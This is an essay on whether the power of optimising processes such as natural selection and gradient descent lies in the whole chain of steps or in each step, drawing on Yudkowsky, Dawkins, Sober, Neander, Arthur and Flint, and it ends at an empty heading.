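# Whether optimisation power belongs to a whole process or only to its steps

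## Steps, processes and the measurement of optimisation

Optimisation here means the movement of a system towards states that rank higher by some criterion. Natural selection does this to populations of organisms, and gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, does it to a network's numerical parameters. Both repeat one small operation many times. An update step is one application of that operation, such as one generation of selection or one gradient step. The whole process is the chain of update steps, each starting from the result of the one before.

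Natural selection and gradient descent both work in steps that do not depend on what will be useful later. Each generation of selection changes a population according to which organisms survive and breed now, and each gradient step changes a program according to the slope of its error at its current settings. Yet series of these steps have produced eyes, wings and capable programs, which a random arrangement of the same parts would almost never produce. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the power to reach such results belongs to the whole series, to the separate steps, or to something that influences both, such as the environment. They also disagree about whether such a series can count as intelligent.

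### Two update rules and a landscape

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population vary, offspring resemble their parents more than other individuals, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects counterexamples to using these conditions as a strict definition, such as a population that meets all three but doesn't change. They still describe the ordinary case well enough. For example, long-legged wolves catch more prey and leave more cubs, which also have long legs. Over many generations, the same cycle could turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

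A textbook model shows how little goes into one round. Let p be the share of a gene variant A in a population where each organism carries two copies of the gene, and let w₂, w₁ and w₀ be the fitness of organisms with two, one and no copies of A. After one generation the share is

p′ = [w₂p² + w₁p(1 − p)] / [w₂p² + 2w₁p(1 − p) + w₀(1 − p)²].

With fitnesses of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, a variant at 50% rises to about 56%, and a variant at 90% rises to about 92%. The right-hand side of the equation uses only quantities from the present generation.

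Some of the trouble comes from the phrase "natural selection". The encyclopedia entry distinguishes a "focused" use, which covers only differential reproduction within one round, from a "capacious" use, which covers the full round, including inheritance. Even the capacious use covers only one round. Explaining how an eye evolves requires adding that the round repeats, and the dispute over steps and processes is largely about what that addition contributes.

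Gradient descent fits on one line:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ).

Here θ is the list of the program's parameters, L (the loss) is a number that grows as the program performs worse, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The computer moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to ∇L, recalculates ∇L for the new parameters, and repeats.

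Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes gradient descent and natural selection in a common form, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The change in θ is a force f, typically a slope, rescaled by a matrix M, plus a bias b (momentum from earlier steps, for instance) and noise ξ. For plain gradient descent, f is −∇L, M just multiplies by η, and the other terms vanish. For natural selection, θ is the population's average traits, f is the slope of fitness against those traits, and M contains the traits' variances and covariances, so selection cannot move a population in a direction in which it has no variation, however steep the slope. Frank presents the law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis. The law describes a single update and provides no reason to expect that many updates will lead to an interesting result.

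How far they get depends on the fitness landscape, a concept Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a map from every possible genotype to its fitness, where two genotypes are neighbours if they differ at a single site. In the limit of strong selection and rare mutation, evolution becomes an adaptive walk, in which the genotype repeatedly changes to a fitter neighbour. A greedy walk always moves to the fittest neighbour. An adaptive walk ends at a peak, a genotype with no fitter neighbour, which may not be the highest peak.

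If a genotype has 20 sites, each either right or wrong, and every right site adds the same amount to fitness, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible genotypes and one is best. A walk that starts with ten sites wrong needs ten accepted mutations to reach it. It can make them in any of 10! (about 3.6 million) orders and cannot get stuck. Real mutations often interact, which geneticists call epistasis. If a mutation that helps in one genotype does harm in another, some of those orders are no longer possible and other fitness peaks may appear. Wright was concerned that populations would get stuck on low peaks.

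### Blind, local and myopic

Writers who call evolution blind may mean any of several limitations. Elster attributes all of them to natural selection in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, but his account can be used to distinguish them.

Variation is blind when new variants arise without regard to whether they will be useful. Elster compares mutations with misprints. Breaking the typesetter's glasses will produce more misprints, but it cannot selectively increase those that would correct factual errors in the first edition. Similarly, X-rays raise the overall rate of mutation without selectively increasing helpful mutations.

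A process is local when its steps are small. Elster assumes that a mutation typically changes a single letter of the genetic code, so a population's fitness rises only until every available mutation would lower it.

Selection's myopia concerns time, not distance. Suppose that a protein has forms A, B and C, where B is better than A and C is better than B. A single mutation can turn A into B or C, but cannot turn B into C. Selection cannot wait for C, so if B appears first, it spreads and C is then out of reach. Suppose instead that C is better than A, A is better than B, and the only route to C is through B. Then B dies out whenever it appears. Elster calls the two missing capacities waiting and the use of indirect strategies. Selection lacks both because the merits of C do not affect the reproduction of organisms that do not yet have it.

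In other cases, steps have some of these properties without the others. Gradient descent is local and myopic, but its steps are not blind as mutations are, because the rule computes their direction from the loss. Drawing whole genotypes at random and keeping the best is blind without being local. A mutation that changed a dozen sites at once would be a long jump, but selection would still keep or discard it based on its present payoff. Blindness also depends on what counts as a step. Each mutation is undirected, yet in Frank's equation selection pushes the population's average along the slope of fitness, as far as the available variation allows. A whole generation therefore has a direction that none of its mutations has, so anyone who argues from the blindness of the steps needs to specify which steps they mean.

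### Counting bits

The usual measure of optimisation power comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. One ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and finds the fraction q that rank at least as high as the outcome reached. The power is −log₂ q, in bits. Where some outcomes are more likely than others to begin with, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) takes q to be the probability that a draw from a default distribution does at least as well. This default distribution is the baseline and represents "no optimisation".

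The second best of eight equally likely outcomes gives q = 2/8, which is 2 bits. An outcome that one draw in a million would match gives log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits. The best of the 20-site genotypes scores exactly 20 bits. A genotype with 19 sites right scores about 15.6, since 21 genotypes do at least that well. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that would have done as well, so the numbers stay manageable for results like Yudkowsky's example of a play as good as Shakespeare's. More than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book would not produce such a play.

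Yudkowsky interprets the figure as how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed that no optimiser was present. A commenter replied that this repeats a known fault of p-values. If every possible optimiser achieves at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a random draw would do as well only once in 1,024 times. This objection seems right, but it applies to using the figure to detect optimisers, not to using it to describe results.

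The baseline is a more serious difficulty. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, imagines a rocket that carries samples home from another planet. One can compare its arrival on Earth with a random position anywhere in the space containing both planets, with all outcomes that release the same energy, or with all orbits of that energy that start from the launch site. The more one assumes about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival and the lower its score. The same is true of the 20-site genotype. The perfect genotype scores 20 bits against a random genotype, but only log₂ 20, about 4.3 bits, against a random single mutation of a predecessor with 19 sites right. The first baseline is natural for somebody interested in the whole process and the second for somebody interested in its last step, so the choice of baseline largely determines where the power seems to be.

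One participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* complained that, to an observer who knew everything, nothing would be an optimiser. Another answered that moving up a ranking defines optimisation, and that bits merely measure it, as length measures an object. The comparison is not quite fair because an object's length, unlike the number of bits, doesn't depend on what anyone expected. Under Alex Flint's alternative definition, an optimising system is one that reaches a few states from many starting points despite disturbance. This definition relies less on an observer's surprise.

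The ranking of outcomes also needs a source. A chess player has a ranking, but evolution, as Altair remarks, has no target written down anywhere. Yudkowsky would infer the ranking from what the system does, and keep it only if positing a goal makes the description of events shorter or the predictions better. Without some such test, anyone could rank whatever a system did highest and call the system a superb optimiser. Altair concedes this loophole but believes he can close it. Some cases in biology fit no ranking. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) points out that one gene variant can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. He denies that such a cycle is optimisation. Each replacement looks like an improvement, but a full cycle improves nothing, which is a problem for judging a process by its individual steps.

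Even a good ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries several ways of including the size of these differences but ends without a satisfactory one. For example, comparing each outcome with the worst one makes the result depend on how bad the worst outcome is, even if it has no chance of happening.

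The formula also has no term for time, energy or number of trials. Random draws need about a million attempts on average to find the best 20-site genotype. Single random mutations, with the harmful ones discarded, need about sixty if ten sites are wrong at the start. Both methods score 20 bits. A commenter on *Optimization* observed that by this standard the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search. A reply in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) says the measure already accounts for resource use implicitly. That is plausible when there is a deadline, because a slow system will have achieved less by then, but if both methods finish, they still get the same score. Yudkowsky keeps the measure in bits as it is and, to assess efficiency, divides the bits by the resources used.

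Some readers want the measure to include the difficulty of the search. One of them argued that a procedure that can find the highest of many hills is more powerful than one that can climb only a single hill, even if the two summits are equally improbable. Yudkowsky replied that difficulty depends on the searcher, and gave checkers as an example. Programmers had already built a program that plays provably correct checkers from the opening position. If a problem that a fixed procedure can solve requires no optimisation power, then checkers requires none, since the program runs as deterministically as water flows downhill. He offered this as a reason to distrust the argument, and it is a good one, because knowing the solution to a problem does not show that nothing had to optimise to produce it. But the score still depends on the baseline. For someone whose expectations already include the program,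 correct play is certain, so q is 1 and the score is zero.

### Four questions that the debate mixes

The number of bits of optimisation power depends on what a result is compared with. Choosing whether to measure the whole process or its steps means choosing whether to compare the final state with a random draw or each state with the alternatives available at the time. Neither comparison identifies what caused the result, what explains it, or whether the thing responsible is intelligent.

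Even within one generation, it is hard to infer causes from the numbers. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that variants can reproduce at different rates without the variation being responsible; luck could give the same figures. The amount of selection is also uncertain, because it depends on how selection is defined. Suppose that organisms with one copy of each gene variant do best, so that the population settles at a stable mixture of the two. After the population has stopped changing, selection continues at full strength if one equates it with the fitness values in the textbook model. It has fallen to zero if one equates it with the covariance between trait and number of offspring, as users of the Price equation do (the identity from which Frank derives his law). The philosophers known as statisticalists go further and deny that selection is a cause at all.

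An event can be among the causes of something and still explain very little about it. The birth of one particular fish may be among the causes of an eye, yet it explains almost nothing about why there are eyes. Someone could hold that only mutations, births and deaths cause anything and still say that the eye makes sense only as the result of a long series of small improvements in sensitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that showing that something can be explained is different from explaining it. Darwin argued that gradual change could produce an eye, but that argument does not trace the steps that actually produced one.

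Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", but the bits measure neither efficiency nor breadth. A process could score an enormous number of bits while working slowly, using many resources and succeeding in only one domain, and it would have little intelligence by this definition. The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, which also lets people reach unlikely goals. Elster thinks human choice is distinguished by the ability to wait and to take detours. A hill-climbing method that used few resources and worked on many kinds of problem would do well by Yudkowsky's definition but still lack this ability.

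## The view that the power lies in accumulation

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins argues that evolution reaches improbable results because each step builds on the last. He contrasts this with single-step selection, which sorts things once and for all. Waves sort the pebbles on a beach by size, and a sieve separates objects that fit through its holes from those that do not. Both produce a little order without any plan. In cumulative selection, the survivors of one round of sorting are the starting point for the next, over many rounds.

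Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, shows how little a single round of selection can do. One of its four chains consists of 146 amino acids, and living things commonly use 20 kinds, so there are 20¹⁴⁶, or about 10¹⁹⁰, possible chains of that length. Shuffling amino acids and discarding the failures would in practice never produce the right chain. Dawkins argues that nothing so complex had to arise all at once. Each change was small enough, relative to what came before, to have arisen by chance, but non-random survival determined which changes later ones could build on.

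### The weasel program

Dawkins's main illustration is a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters, counting spaces. The chance of typing it in one random attempt on a keyboard with 26 capital letters and a space bar is 1 in 27²⁸, or about 1 in 10⁴⁰ (133 bits relative to random typing). Dawkins estimates that his computer would need about 10³⁰ years if it started afresh on each attempt.

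He then changed the procedure. The computer starts with 28 random characters and copies them repeatedly, with occasional random errors. It picks the copy that most resembles the target, however slight the resemblance, and makes the next batch of copies from that one. In the first run, the phrase still looked like gibberish after ten generations. After thirty it read METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL, and it matched the target in generation 43. Two further runs took 64 and 41 generations.

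Comparing 43 generations with 10⁴⁰ attempts slightly overstates the program's advantage, because each generation contains many copies, and Dawkins does not give the number. This makes little difference, since a thousand copies per generation would bring the first run to only 43,000 phrases. The program could even work without batches, by changing one randomly chosen character at a time and keeping the change only if it corrects an error. The last error is the hardest to correct, since only one of the 28 × 26 = 728 possible changes will do it. Starting from a phrase with every character wrong, the expected waits for all 28 corrections add up to about 2,900 attempts.

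In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), the computer scientist Rudy Arthur describes the program as locking each correct letter in place. Dawkins's own description includes no such lock. In his version the computer can miscopy a correct letter, and correct letters survive because the copies that keep them usually match the target better. The difference matters because a lock requires separate information about each letter, whereas Dawkins's procedure needs only one overall score for each phrase, which is closer to what an organism's survival provides.

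Dawkins concedes that the model is "misleading in important ways", because the computer compares every phrase with a distant target, whereas evolution has none. Evolution always selects for short-term survival or reproduction, and any progress towards a distant goal is a by-product. Dawkins then wrote a second program, which draws shapes and has no built-in target picture.

The concession is right, but the program's steps are still myopic in the same sense as those of natural selection, because in each generation the computer uses only the present number of matches. The unrealistic part is the score, which Dawkins defined so that every gain is also a move towards the finished phrase. Nothing guarantees this in nature, where a mutation that helps now may not lead to further improvement.

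### Whether selection creates or only spreads

Some philosophers and biologists would accept everything Dawkins demonstrated and still deny that selection creates anything. They argue that mutation makes new traits and selection only spreads or removes them. Razeto-Barry and Frick (2011), in *Probabilistic causation and the explanatory role of natural selection*, call this the non-creative view and trace it to the nineteenth century. The geneticist T. H. Morgan held a version of it in 1932. He thought that without selection all the known forms of life would exist, along with a vast number of others that selection has destroyed. R. A. Fisher, a founder of population genetics, took the opposite view and called selection a mechanism for generating "an exceedingly high degree of improbability".

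The philosopher Elliott Sober argued more narrowly in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that selection explains how common a trait is in a population, but not why any individual has it. Suppose a school only lets children into a room if they read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not how any of them learned to read. Similarly, selection may explain why opposable thumbs are common, but it takes the theory of inheritance to explain why Sober himself has them.

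Karen Neander replied that this picture leaves out accumulation. Earlier selection affects which variants are likely to arise later. Suppose a trait needs two mutations in the same lineage, each occurring in one birth in a million, in a population of a million asexual organisms. If only one organism in each generation carries the first mutation, the second will occur in a carrier about once in a million generations. If selection has spread the first mutation to the whole population, the second will occur in a carrier about once every generation. The mutation rate is the same in both cases, but selection has made the second mutation a million times more likely to occur in an organism that already has the first. In that sense, selection helps to create the trait.

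Neander's own illustration was a lottery in which the winning ticket has seven numbers between 1 and 30. A player who redraws all seven numbers each time wins about once in 22 billion draws. One who keeps the correct numbers and redraws only the others needs fewer than 80 draws on average.

Sober answered in 1995 with a small family tree, which *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch 2012) reconstructs. One organism has trait B and leaves no offspring. Another has trait G and leaves two, both with G. Selection for G explains why the two organisms left different numbers of offspring. But if selection had favoured B instead, the second organism would have had either no offspring or offspring with G. Those same two offspring would not have had B in either case, so Sober concludes that selection does not explain why they have G rather than B. He compares this to his sweet tooth, which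 explains why there is a dessert in front of him but not why it is cake rather than ice cream.

Neander and Sober were partly answering different questions. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, takes Sober's claim to be about why an individual has its traits rather than "the very same individual having different traits", and argues that Bence Nanay, a later critic of Sober, does not address that claim. Razeto-Barry and Frick make a similar complaint about Neander, who used one label for both the origin of kinds of trait and the traits of particular individuals. They think Sober never considered the first. If so, he could be right about individuals without much weakening the view that the power lies in accumulation. Selection's preservation of a long series of earlier changes would still explain why there are eyes at all.

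Birch thinks Sober is wrong about individuals as well. One could know everything about how a chameleon develops its sticky tongue, he says, and still be amazed when it crawls out of its egg, climbs a tree and catches an insect. If selection explains nothing about individuals, then nothing explains why the animal fits its surroundings so well.

Birch objects to the test of relevance on which Sober and his defenders rely. By that test, a cause helps to explain why one thing happened rather than another only if changing the cause would have brought about the other. The test fails when two causes each block the alternative. Suppose that leaves on the line in London and a drivers' strike in Paris both prevent a traveller from reaching Paris. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would alone have got him there, so both count as irrelevant under the test. Birch then describes a dark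 moth whose parents carried the gene variant for dark colour, in a place where pale moths never survive long enough to breed. If the parents had carried the pale variant, the moth would not have been pale, because it would never have existed. Under the test, the parents' genes are therefore irrelevant to the moth's colour, which is absurd.

Birch replaces the test with a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which is to construct the most plausible history in which the alternative happened and then identify the events that would have had to be different. Suppose that in a population of asexual organisms with genotype AB, the single mutants Ab and aB are less fit. A plausible history in which one particular descendant has genotype ab requires both mutations and different selection, because otherwise the intermediate forms would have died out before producing that descendant. Selection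 therefore helps to explain why the descendant has AB. Birch expects the same result wherever unfit intermediates separate two traits, so selection would also help to explain why a particular bat has fur rather than feathers.

This is a good reply to Sober if one accepts Strevens's procedure, and the moth example is a strong reason to reject the older test. But the reply gives only limited support to the accumulation view. In the AB example, selection removes every new genotype and the population ends as it began, so selection is relevant to the individual's traits even though it has built nothing.

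Razeto-Barry and Frick defend the creative view while agreeing with Sober about individuals. They argue that, given that a certain organism exists, past selection usually makes no difference to the probability that it has one trait rather than another. One exception is the water flea *Daphnia*, which grows defences when predators are common, since selection can affect how common those predators are. For kinds of trait, they apply a standard account of probabilistic causation, in which A causes B if B is more likely with A than without it, other relevant factors being equal.

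If a trait needs only one mutation, selection fails this test, because mutation is blind. If the trait needs several, selection passes. In a population of N organisms, a neutral mutation that arises in one of them will eventually spread to all with probability 1/N. For a mutation with a selective advantage s, the probability is

(1 − e⁻²ˢ) / (1 − e⁻²ᴺˢ).

In a population of 1,000, an advantage of 1% raises a mutation's probability of spreading from 0.1% to about 2%, or roughly twentyfold. For a trait that needs n mutations, Razeto-Barry and Frick raise each probability to the power n, assuming that the mutations do not interact and that each has spread or disappeared before the next arises. Ten such mutations are then about nine trillion times more likely to spread with selection than without it. This slightly overstates how much selection raises the probability of the trait's origin, because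 the trait exists once the tenth mutation occurs, even if that mutation never spreads. Counting only the nine mutations that must spread still gives a factor of about 470 billion.

The result is large because the improvements from each step multiply, since no single step improves the odds by more than a factor of about twenty. But every factor in the product belongs to one step, so someone who thinks that only the steps have optimisation power could accept the whole calculation.

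### Accumulation without reproduction

Most of these arguments assume a reproducing population. Arthur argues that accumulation doesn't require one. In his account, a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly over time, some of its states last longer than others, and its present state is about as persistent as its recent ones. He calls the last condition memory. A system soon varies out of a short-lived state but stays longer in a long-lived one, so an observer who looks at a random moment will probably find a persistent state. Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection are the special case in which the system is a population and its patterns persist through survival and reproduction.

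Arthur's model is a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, whose target is the weasel line without its spaces. There is only one lock, and nothing copies it. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take about 10²⁵ years on average to reach the target. In the cumulative version, correct wheels stay where they are and only the others spin. If L is the number of wheels that start wrong and p is the chance that a wrong wheel comes right in one step, here 1/26, the expected number of steps is

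L/p − (L − 1)

when the wheels must come right in a fixed order, and approximately

(ln L + 0.577)/p

when any order will do. For the lock, the first formula gives 576 seconds, a little under ten minutes, and the second gives about a minute and a half.

The gap is so large because the length of the phrase is an exponent in the formula for the random search, so doubling the length squares the waiting time. Doubling the length roughly doubles the time when the order is fixed, and adds only about 18 seconds when it is not. Adding searchers hardly helps the random method. A single searcher making a billion attempts can expect to find a particular sequence of six letters, while a billion such searchers can expect to find one of only twelve.

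Arthur also considers the case where correct letters can become wrong again. Above a rate of loss he calls the error threshold, new matches disappear too quickly for later ones to build on them, and the search becomes effectively random. Variation continues and good states still last longer than bad ones, but little carries over from one step to the next. Within the model, this is very direct support for the accumulation view, because weakening memory alone removes the advantage over random search.

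The recipe also excludes some processes that repeat without accumulating. Random search is excluded because it has no memory. Pouring gravel through ever finer sieves takes many stages, but the stones never change, so the process only filters what was there at the start. Arthur does include stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a random selection of the training data. Poor parameter settings don't last because they produce large steps, while good ones produce small steps. He admits that the gradient biases the variation, but thinks including biased searches does little harm. Including them does stretch the recipe, though, because gradient steps, unlike mutations, are not blind.

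For Arthur, an adaptation is complex if a random search would take an extremely long time to find it, usually much longer than the lifetime of the system. By this definition, the letter A repeated 23 times is as complex as the weasel line, since a random search would take as long to find either. Complexity also depends on the starting point, so the complete line is not a complex adaptation if 22 of its 23 letters are already right. Arthur regards this as an advantage, because a slightly longer limb should not count as complex, but two limbs where there were none should. The number of bits of optimisation power similarly depends on the baseline.

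Arthur distinguishes this "search complexity" from structural complexity, the number and diversity of a thing's parts. Cumulative selection increases structural complexity only if more intricate states last longer. Some cave fish, for example, have lost their sight, and some organisms have evolved shorter genomes. Accumulation can therefore explain how a lineage finds what chance would almost never find, but it gives no general reason for life to become more elaborate. Meeting the conditions for cumulative selection also doesn't establish how a particular trait evolved. Arthur accepts that neutral changes may have produced much of the complexity of the machinery in cells.

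### The need for a path

The weasel program, Neander's lottery and Arthur's lock all support the conclusion that a chain of steps can quickly reach a result that separate attempts would almost certainly never reach, if each improvement is likely enough to arise by chance and the system keeps it. All three models guarantee the improvements by counting every correct letter or number regardless of the others.

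Suppose that Dawkins's computer could recognise only the complete phrase. All the imperfect phrases would tie, so the computer would have to pick among them at random. It would still copy, vary and select, and each generation would still start from the one before, but the search would again take something like 10⁴⁰ attempts. To find the phrase faster, accumulation also needs a score that rises as the copies get closer to it.

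Opponents of Darwin have long attacked this point. Dawkins discusses C. E. Raven's argument about cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests and whose chicks throw out the host's young. Raven claimed that each of these habits is useless without the others, so they must all have appeared at once. Dawkins replies that a rudimentary version of such a system is better than none, and that half an eye may at least reveal the direction of a predator. These claims about cuckoos and eyes are plausible, but they don't follow from anything in the weasel program.

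Michael Behe, a creationist critic of Darwinism, objected that the argument for creative selection assumes its conclusion. He said its proponents start with a finished trait, suppose that selection favoured every step towards it, and conclude that selection made the trait more likely. Razeto-Barry and Frick agree that assuming every mutation was advantageous would be tautological. They propose comparing our world with one in which no new trait gives its possessor a significant advantage. By their test, selection is creative if the kinds of trait found on Earth would have been less likely to arise in that other world. They treat this as an empirical matter, and mention rival explanations that might reduce the role of selection, such as long series of neutral steps and order that arises spontaneously in networks of genes.

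Arthur illustrates the difficulty with a word game. Changing HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time takes four changes if any string of letters is allowed. If every intermediate must be an English word, it can be done in five, through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. The change from TEAL to TELL brings no new letter into place, so a rule that accepted only closer matches to TAIL would not make it. For other pairs of words there may be no route at all. Arthur's fixed-order formula covers the worst case in which a route exists, where there is only one path to the target. Even then, the expected time grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. But where there is no path, extra rounds of selection do not help, and whether a path usually exists in nature depends on the fitness landscape and the available variants.

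## The view that the optimiser is the whole physical system

When a computer adjusts a number, the optimiser might be the rule for adjusting it, the machine that applies the rule, or the machine and the number together. Alex Flint (2020) argues in *The ground of optimization* that it is the machine and the number together. He holds that the optimiser is a complete physical system, and that one cannot in general pick out a part of it that does the optimising.

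He defines an optimising system by how its configurations change, where a configuration is a full arrangement of the system's parts. Such a system tends to move into a small set of configurations (the target set) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, builders might live in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint for a house. If an intruder removes some walls at night, the builders replace them in the morning, and the chamber still ends up containing the house. If the intruder scrambled all the atoms in the chamber, no builders would be left to finish the house, so that configuration is outside the basin of attraction.

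Yudkowsky measures how improbable the finished result was. A lucky dart throw could score well by that measure but would fail Flint's test, because the dart would have landed elsewhere if someone had jogged the thrower's arm.

### Finding the square root of two

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². This function is zero at √2 and its slope is 4x(x² − 2), so each step replaces the current estimate x with

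x − 4ηx(x² − 2),

where η again sets the length of the step. The program starts at x = 1. If η is 0.05, the slope of −4 moves the estimate up by 0.2, to 1.2. The next four estimates are 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and 1.413, and √2 is about 1.414.

Suppose someone pauses the program at this point and overwrites the estimate with 2. The slope at 2 is 16, so the next step moves the estimate down by 0.8, to 1.2. The program has been at 1.2 before, and from there it follows the same path to √2. The interference adds a few steps, but the program still reaches the same answer if it has time to converge. Most programs don't recover like this. For example, overwriting a variable in the main loop of a web server will usually crash it or make it give a wrong result.

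Flint takes the basin to include every number that the computer can store as an estimate, but the basin is smaller than that. With steps of this length, any estimate between 0 and about 2.6 leads to √2. An estimate of exactly 0 never moves, because the slope there is zero. If the estimate is overwritten with 3, the next step takes it to −1.2, and later steps take it towards −√2, which is also a minimum. If it is overwritten with 4, the next step takes it to −7.2, and later steps take it further and further from both roots. The example still works, because Flint expects every basin to have an edge.

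Someone who saw only the move from 1 to 1.2 could not tell that the program had this property, because a program that added 0.2 every time would make the same first move, then pass √2 and never return. Seeing a complete run would not be enough either, because a program that added the stored amounts 0.2, 0.134, 0.059 and so on would produce the same estimates. But if someone overwrote the fifth estimate with 2, that program would end near 2. The property depends on whether trajectories from many different states, including interrupted ones, arrive at the same place. A defender of the steps can fairly point out that the update rule, applied to every possible estimate, determines all of those trajectories, but no single application of the rule contains that information.

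In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Daniel Filan suggests a test that applies to single steps. He counts gradient ascent, the uphill version of gradient descent, as an optimisation algorithm because he can tell that each iteration improves its objective a little. Such a test is attractive because one could apply it to a program's code without running the program. But improvement at every step doesn't guarantee that a program will reach its target. A program that started at 1 and added 0.1, then 0.05, halving the amount each time, would get closer to √2 at every step but never pass 1.2.

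### Balls, billiards and trees

A ball in a valley is a very simple optimising system. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if it is pushed on the way down. Billiard balls bouncing around a table also come to rest, but moving one by a few inches changes where they stop. They do not tend towards a small set of final arrangements despite the disturbance, so Flint does not count the table as an optimising system. He does not count a satellite either, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

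His most useful example is a tree in a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. The target set contains all the arrangements in which the tree has grown as large as its biology and surroundings allow. Cutting off a branch changes which of these arrangements it reaches, but the tree still grows towards one of them. If someone cuts it down at the base, it can sprout a new trunk.

Flint argues that natural selection is not the optimiser here, because no part of the cube corresponds to it. Selection may explain why there was a seed with these abilities, but it does not drive the growth of one tree. A product of selection can therefore be an optimising system with its own target. The tree's DNA is a better candidate for the optimiser, but it does nothing without the machinery of the cell, and every cell has a copy, so damage to a few copies hardly affects the tree.

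### Engine and object

Flint describes optimising systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability. Robustness is the range of disturbances a system can absorb, measured by both the number of kinds and their size. Adding a robot that moves the ball towards the bottom of the valley increases robustness, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it. But the robot also introduces new weaknesses. Changing one bit in its memory might disable it, while no change that small would stop a ball from rolling. Systems therefore can't always be ranked on a single scale of robustness.

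Duality is how far a system can be separated into an engine that does the optimising and an object it works on. A robot moving a vase has high duality. The robot can still complete the task if someone moves the vase, but not if someone cuts the robot's wires. A tree has almost no duality. Natural selection seems closer to the tree, because the organisms that change over the generations also produce the change by surviving and breeding.

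Retargetability is how easily a tiny physical change can give the system a new target. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, and changing one 2 to a 3 in the square-root program makes it find √3. Redirecting the ball requires reshaping the valley. Changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells at once.

Flint does not look for a separate part that does the optimising in every system, partly in reply to Filan, who asked whether his liver optimises his bank balance. Without a liver he would earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine anything else it could do that would make him much richer. If a system optimises whatever would be much lower without it, then the liver absurdly counts as optimising his bank balance. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that asking whether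 the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

The comparison with orbits goes too far, because duality comes in degrees. In the square-root program, someone could find the division by experiment, since the program recovers from changes to the estimate but not from most changes to the code. Flint's argument works better as a warning against assuming that every system has such a division.

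### A solver with no steps

A program can find an optimum, and so seem to optimise, without starting from a guess and repeatedly improving it. In the discussion of Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), an essay on two kinds of optimisation, a commenter described a program that differentiates a convex (bowl-shaped) function and solves algebraically for the point where the slope is zero. Given (x − 3)², it would derive 2(x − 3), set this to zero and output 3.

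A defender of Flint's definition replied that the program's execution is still a trajectory through the computer's physical states. The commenter objected that the target set must lie inside the basin, whereas the computer's state before the calculation might have nothing in common with its state afterwards. One can meet this objection by considering only the memory cells that hold the output. At the start they might contain anything, including the right answer they contain at the end, so the target set lies inside the basin.

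This defence works for every deterministic program that produces an output, including one that always prints 7. When the commenter pointed this out in a related exchange, the definition's defender accepted it. This is a serious weakness in the defence, which also conflicts with Flint's own classification, in which a program that identifies faces in a single pass through a neural network is not an optimising system.

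A better reply is that the solver reaches an optimum but isn't much of an optimising system. If someone changes a line of its algebra halfway through, no later step corrects the error, whereas gradient descent would correct a comparable change to its estimate. Yet both programs get the same score in bits, so an improbable result does not by itself show that a cumulative process produced it.

### How to count the states

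The definition requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, but their relative sizes depend on how one describes the system. One commenter imagined adding variables that do nothing except return to zero after every step. Adding a hundred such variables, each either 0 or 1 at the start, makes the basin 2¹⁰⁰ times larger and leaves the target set the same size. Any system could be made to look like an extremely powerful optimiser this way.

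Flint requires systems to be described by their physical configurations, which excludes variables that exist only on paper. But in a computer that repeatedly wipes a hundred memory cells, the variables are physical, and the computer still does nothing impressive. The commenter suggested choosing the simplest adequate description, but admitted that people with different assumptions might still choose different ones.

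Another commenter asked about a metal bar, in which heat spreads until the temperature is uniform, whatever the starting temperatures, and warming one end only delays this. A third thought the definition would include almost anything, even a leaf. Flint's treatment of the universe suggests an answer about the bar. The universe is moving towards maximum disorder, but he says that nearly all of its possible configurations are already at or near it, so the target set is almost as large as the basin and the universe is at best an extremely weak optimising system.

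Whether this answer works depends on how one counts possibilities. Suppose that each of 100 gas molecules can be in the left or right half of a box, and that an even spread means 40 to 60 molecules on the left. If only the number on the left matters, there are 101 possibilities, and 21 of them are even spreads. If it matters which molecules are where, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, and about 96% of them are even spreads. An even spread is therefore a fairly small target only on the first count. The same applies to heat in the bar, so Flint can exclude it only by counting microscopic arrangements.

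### Attractors under another name

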